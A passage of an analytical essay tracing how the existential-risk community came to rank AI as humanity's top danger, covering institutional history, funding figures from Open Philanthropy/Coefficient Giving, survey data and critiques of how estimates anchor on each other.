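In May 2001 Bostrom, then at Yale, told the Extropian mailing list that he had a "presentable version" of the paper he had given at a Foresight Institute gathering. Extropians hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sandberg also wrote to the list. Members had been arguing about nanotechnology and superintelligence for years, which helps explain why both ranked so high in 2002, when few academics thought of either as a threat to humanity.

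AI and nanotechnology each had a small organisation working on its dangers. The Singularity Institute worked on AI, and Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002. The AI work grew much faster. By 2015 Open Philanthropy could find very few people who had worked on the dangers of Drexler's machines. Drexler joined the Oxford institute and published a long report on AI there in 2019. Foresight Institute now gives grants for AI safety.

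The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with money from the technology writer James Martin. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), it had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its early years, and its first major project was a European study of human enhancement. Its 2008 conference on catastrophic risk covered AI among other topics, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. Participants who ranked AI and nanotechnology equally in the survey may have just heard Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate for worrying about AI, make his case.

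Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the second big university centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge in 2012. It had close ties to the Oxford institute, whose administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the Cambridge centre's founding executive director.

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found that a small group had written most of the field's foundational papers. The most prominent works included Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom and Ord were colleagues for years, so their agreement about AI is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

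### How the institute turned to AI

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically on AI, with speakers including Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Around the same time it moved away from human enhancement, whose likely effects over the coming years looked minor compared with those of AI and global catastrophes.

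Between 2005 and 2016, 60% of the institute's money came from an Oxford school that Martin had funded. The rest came in equal parts from private donors and from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted help with its models of catastrophe. Funding rose substantially after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The institute's researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. An AI governance group started in 2017 became the institute's largest team.

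Sandberg worked at the institute and warns that his history is incomplete and biased. But the dates of the conference, the appointments and the grants fit his account that Bostrom and his colleagues turned to AI before anyone offered them much money to work on it.

The people worried about AI also had close links to the companies building it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. Allan Dafoe, who set up the Oxford governance group, later went to work at DeepMind. Such links give safety researchers access to the technology, but they make it harder to find AI experts with no stake in how people see it.

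Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's Faculty of Philosophy in its closing statement, which Ough quotes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The faculty had not let the institute hire or raise money since 2020, so the closure is not evidence that donors had lost interest in existential risk.

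### Grants for AI and for everything else

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other global catastrophic risks. AI received 59% of that total, close to its 60% share of the risk on Ord's list. The match is probably a coincidence, because not all the AI grants concerned existential risk, and a sensible funder also considers how much a grant would reduce a risk and who else is funding the work.

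Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and increased its total giving by more than half that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The later figures below come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They cover technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring more people into the field, so they don't match the 2021 category exactly.

| Period | AI | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
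|---|---|---|---|
| All grants to December 2021 | $196 million | $99 million | 2.0 |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far | Not comparable |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who put the risk of extinction from AI at about 50% that September. A funder would naturally choose people who take the problem seriously, but as a result, the people with the most time to study AI risk, and the best platform for discussing it, are often those who already consider it high.

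Biosecurity has gained money too, so its share is small mostly because AI grants grew. *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* similarly found that Open Philanthropy's spending on other catastrophic risks stayed about level for five years while its spending on AI grew. A reader doubted this because the Cambridge centre and two other organisations that study a range of catastrophes had all shrunk. The breakdown left out other funders, which may explain the difference. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*.

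Coefficient Giving attributes its new urgency mainly to faster AI progress, including AI agents that write software and AI companies' rapid revenue growth. It also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. The second reason would justify larger grants even if the danger had not changed.

### What effective altruists prioritised and researchers published

Surveys of effective altruists show the same move towards AI over a longer period. In 2015 global health and poverty was clearly their top cause. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that AI had drawn level with it by 2024. About 35% of the roughly 1,850 respondents called AI a top priority, compared with 15% for biosecurity. Ratings for nuclear security and climate change rose between 2018 and 2020 and then fell, with climate change reaching its lowest rating yet.

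People who were more involved in effective altruism gave AI higher priority and climate change lower priority. People who rated AI highly were also more likely to disagree that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. Involvement may persuade people, or people who don't care about AI may drift away.

At least some people did change their minds. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had switched causes since joining effective altruism, and 54% of those, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. But a person can prioritize AI because it seems neglected, without thinking it more likely than other dangers to cause extinction.

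Academic attention has been more evenly spread. Jehn and colleagues searched for papers that used the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found about ten from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the papers. AI was the largest subject, followed closely by climate change. The mix of subjects has stayed fairly similar since 2010. The main exception was 2020, when papers on pandemics increased while the total fell, perhaps because researchers had dropped other work to deal with COVID-19.

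Nanotechnology and nuclear war each had too few connected papers to form a group. For nuclear war, this probably reflects the search terms more than a lack of research, because people have studied it for decades without calling it an existential risk. Nanotechnology has no comparable body of work elsewhere on how it might cause extinction.

### Whether attention came before the estimates

| Period | Estimates of AI risk | People and money |
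|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5% in the Oxford survey, level with nanotechnology | Oxford institute has a handful of staff and mainly studies human enhancement |
| 2009–2014 | No new survey covering all the dangers | First Oxford conference and appointments on AI; *Superintelligence* |
| 2015–2018 | AI researchers' median is 5% | First large grants |
| 2020–2022 | Ord 10%, tournament experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Open Philanthropy's AI grants reach $196 million |
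| 2023–2026 | AI researchers' median still 5% in 2023; LEAP forecasters later expect AI to matter more | Coefficient Giving's yearly AI grants rise from $168 million to a projected $1 billion |

Attention might explain why AI reached joint first place in 2008, since the participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes and the organisers had chosen the speakers. Money can't explain it, because hardly anyone was funding research on AI's dangers.

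The grants from 2015 onwards came before Ord's estimate and could have influenced it by funding arguments and research. But the AI researchers' median did not rise between 2016 and 2023, as it should have if more money simply led to higher estimates. Climate change received almost as much attention as AI in the papers that Jehn and colleagues counted, yet stayed near the bottom of the rankings. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear policy was one of Ord's reasons for thinking nuclear risk had risen.

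Money and attention seem to have had more influence on which dangers anyone estimated at all. Nobody asked the 2022 forecasters for the chance of extinction from nanotechnology, so anyone compiling a list today has no recent expert figure to include. The danger then looks less important, which gives the next organisers a reason to leave it out again, even if no one has decided that nanotechnology is safe.

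### How one number leads to the next

A published estimate can also influence later ones. Suppose a forecaster's own view of a risk is $o$, but the forecaster has seen a published figure $a$ and gives it weight $w$. If people average such small probabilities by their order of magnitude, the new estimate is

$$e=a^{w}o^{1-w}$$

With invented values of 0.1% for $o$, 5% for $a$ and 0.3 for $w$, the result is about 0.32%, more than three times the forecaster's own view. The next reader then sees two published estimates well above 0.1% and may not realise that one depends partly on the other.

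A researcher who compiled a database of estimates in 2020 was willing to bet that most readers had seen figures from the 2008 Oxford survey. The survey had influenced the researcher's own choice of career. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called its estimates unreliable but still took one of their three figures from it. The researcher predicted that people would soon use Ord's numbers in the same way.

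Beard and colleagues found that people who study existential risk often cited poorly supported figures even when better ones existed. For example, one widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt was higher than most others, and volcanologists often considered it too pessimistic. Part of the reason may be that a precise number from a famous person is easier to repeat than a careful range from a group. Authors also have an incentive to hide their doubts and leave out their reasoning, because critics could attack either. All the sources that Beard and colleagues found on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, so there was no better-supported kind of estimate to cite.

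In the 2022 tournament, the background material on AI risk included seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, a range of 0–10%, and 0.05%. One reader suspected that these estimates had pulled the experts towards their median of 3%. A participant who had put extinction from AI at 22% suspected instead that others saw the 10% from Ord, and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as the extreme "doomer" position and did not want to go higher. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of the group had copied Carlsmith's method with their own numbers.

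These figures may therefore have raised some answers and lowered others. They didn't determine the result, because the superforecasters had the same material and gave a median of 0.38%. The choice of participants may have mattered more. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Surveys of existential risk researchers may select for worried people, but experts recruited from other fields can have professional reasons to sound less worried than they are. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed to other natural catastrophes, asked why disease should be different, and had them imagine what such a pathogen would be like. After that, only one expert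 still called it impossible. Either Manheim helped them consider a possibility they had dismissed too quickly, or he talked them into it. The experts still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

### The case that the ranking reflects a community

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize the definition of existential risk. In the summary to a 2024 reprint, they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach measures a catastrophe by the enormous future value that humanity would lose, and draws on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ideas that most people don't share. (Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.) Cremer and Kemp call the approach undemocratic and say it suits elites who are helping to create the risks.

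The choice of definition can change the order of the dangers. A permanent AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if billions survive it, but a famine that kills two billion people does not if civilisation recovers. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might instead rank the dangers by expected deaths, which could put nuclear war first. In 2022, the superforecasters rated nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

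The philosopher Émile Torres, who once worked in the field and later became one of its harshest critics, traces the hope for superintelligence and the fear of it to the same transhumanist movement, and the early mailing lists support that history. Thorstad's complaint that Ord offers thin evidence for extinction from engineered pandemics adds to the case, because readers are left to trust Ord's judgement.

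The field also depends on a few donors, several of whom made their fortunes in technology. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Tallinn. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described losing friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish the paper she wrote with Kemp and whether it would cost the two of them and their institutions funding.

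Members of one community defined the outcome, wrote most of the early lists, advised the donors, helped recruit the experts and supplied the figures those experts read before they answered. An early error could have survived every step, and later results would have seemed to confirm it independently.

A person who recommends grants replied to Cremer that well-argued criticism of the community's orthodoxy would count strongly in an applicant's favour. Researchers who expect punishment may still keep quiet, even if no funder intends to punish them. Another reader defended the concentration of money and influence, arguing that everyone benefits when communities with different values specialise in different problems. This may justify how donors divide their money, but it does not help anyone estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which does not depend on values once everyone agrees on a definition.

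The history of nanotechnology is a better reply to the claim that the ranking merely preserved its founders' interests. If that were true, nanotechnology should still be near the top, since Bostrom ranked it first and presented the list to nanotechnology enthusiasts. The Oxford institute also gave up most of its work on human enhancement, a central transhumanist interest. But the community replaced these subjects with AI, which had fascinated many of the same people since the 1990s. The change shows that they could lose interest in a favourite subject, but not that they would notice if they had overestimated AI.

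Evidence from outside the community carries more weight. The superforecasters had few ties to effective altruism and gave low estimates for every danger, yet they put AI first as a cause of extinction. The broader LEAP panel attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. However, people close to the community organised these surveys, and the community's main funder has paid for some of the Forecasting Research Institute's work. Those ties could explain why the organisers asked so much about AI. They explain less well why the superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war and engineered pathogens, since the same tournament asked about all three.

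The critics are therefore most persuasive about the size of the estimates, the definition behind them and the dangers the lists leave out. Their argument that AI ranks first only because of who was asked is weaker.

### A shift within the AI entry

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question about AI. The summit's question covered all causes, but much of the gap probably comes from who was asked. The organisers noted that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves their attention.

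The attendees surveyed also said whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeovers by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more resources put into this danger. Takeovers by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Attendees who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned fairly strongly towards less.

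Attendees may still have worried about misaligned AI despite its negative score. It already receives a lot of money, and at least one respondent answered mainly according to which problems seemed most neglected. The question was also ambiguous about whether the budget was fixed, so some people may have asked for more of everything while others assumed that more for one danger meant less for another.

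One critic thought that the process had produced the poll's result, because the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, given them memos by prominent members of the community that promoted work on human takeovers, and then polled them. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed five groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic AI researchers. One attendee thought that about half of these groups had been decently represented.

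An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos got the most attention. The organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought the critic had exaggerated it. Without the dates of the individual answers, outsiders cannot check how much the memos mattered.

Bostrom already included a human takeover among his "shrieks" in 2002. Most lists would count both human and AI takeovers under AI, so a shift in concern from one to the other would not change AI's place in the ranking. But if the next questionnaire lists them separately, unpacking bias could raise AI's total, as it may have raised nanotechnology's in 2008.
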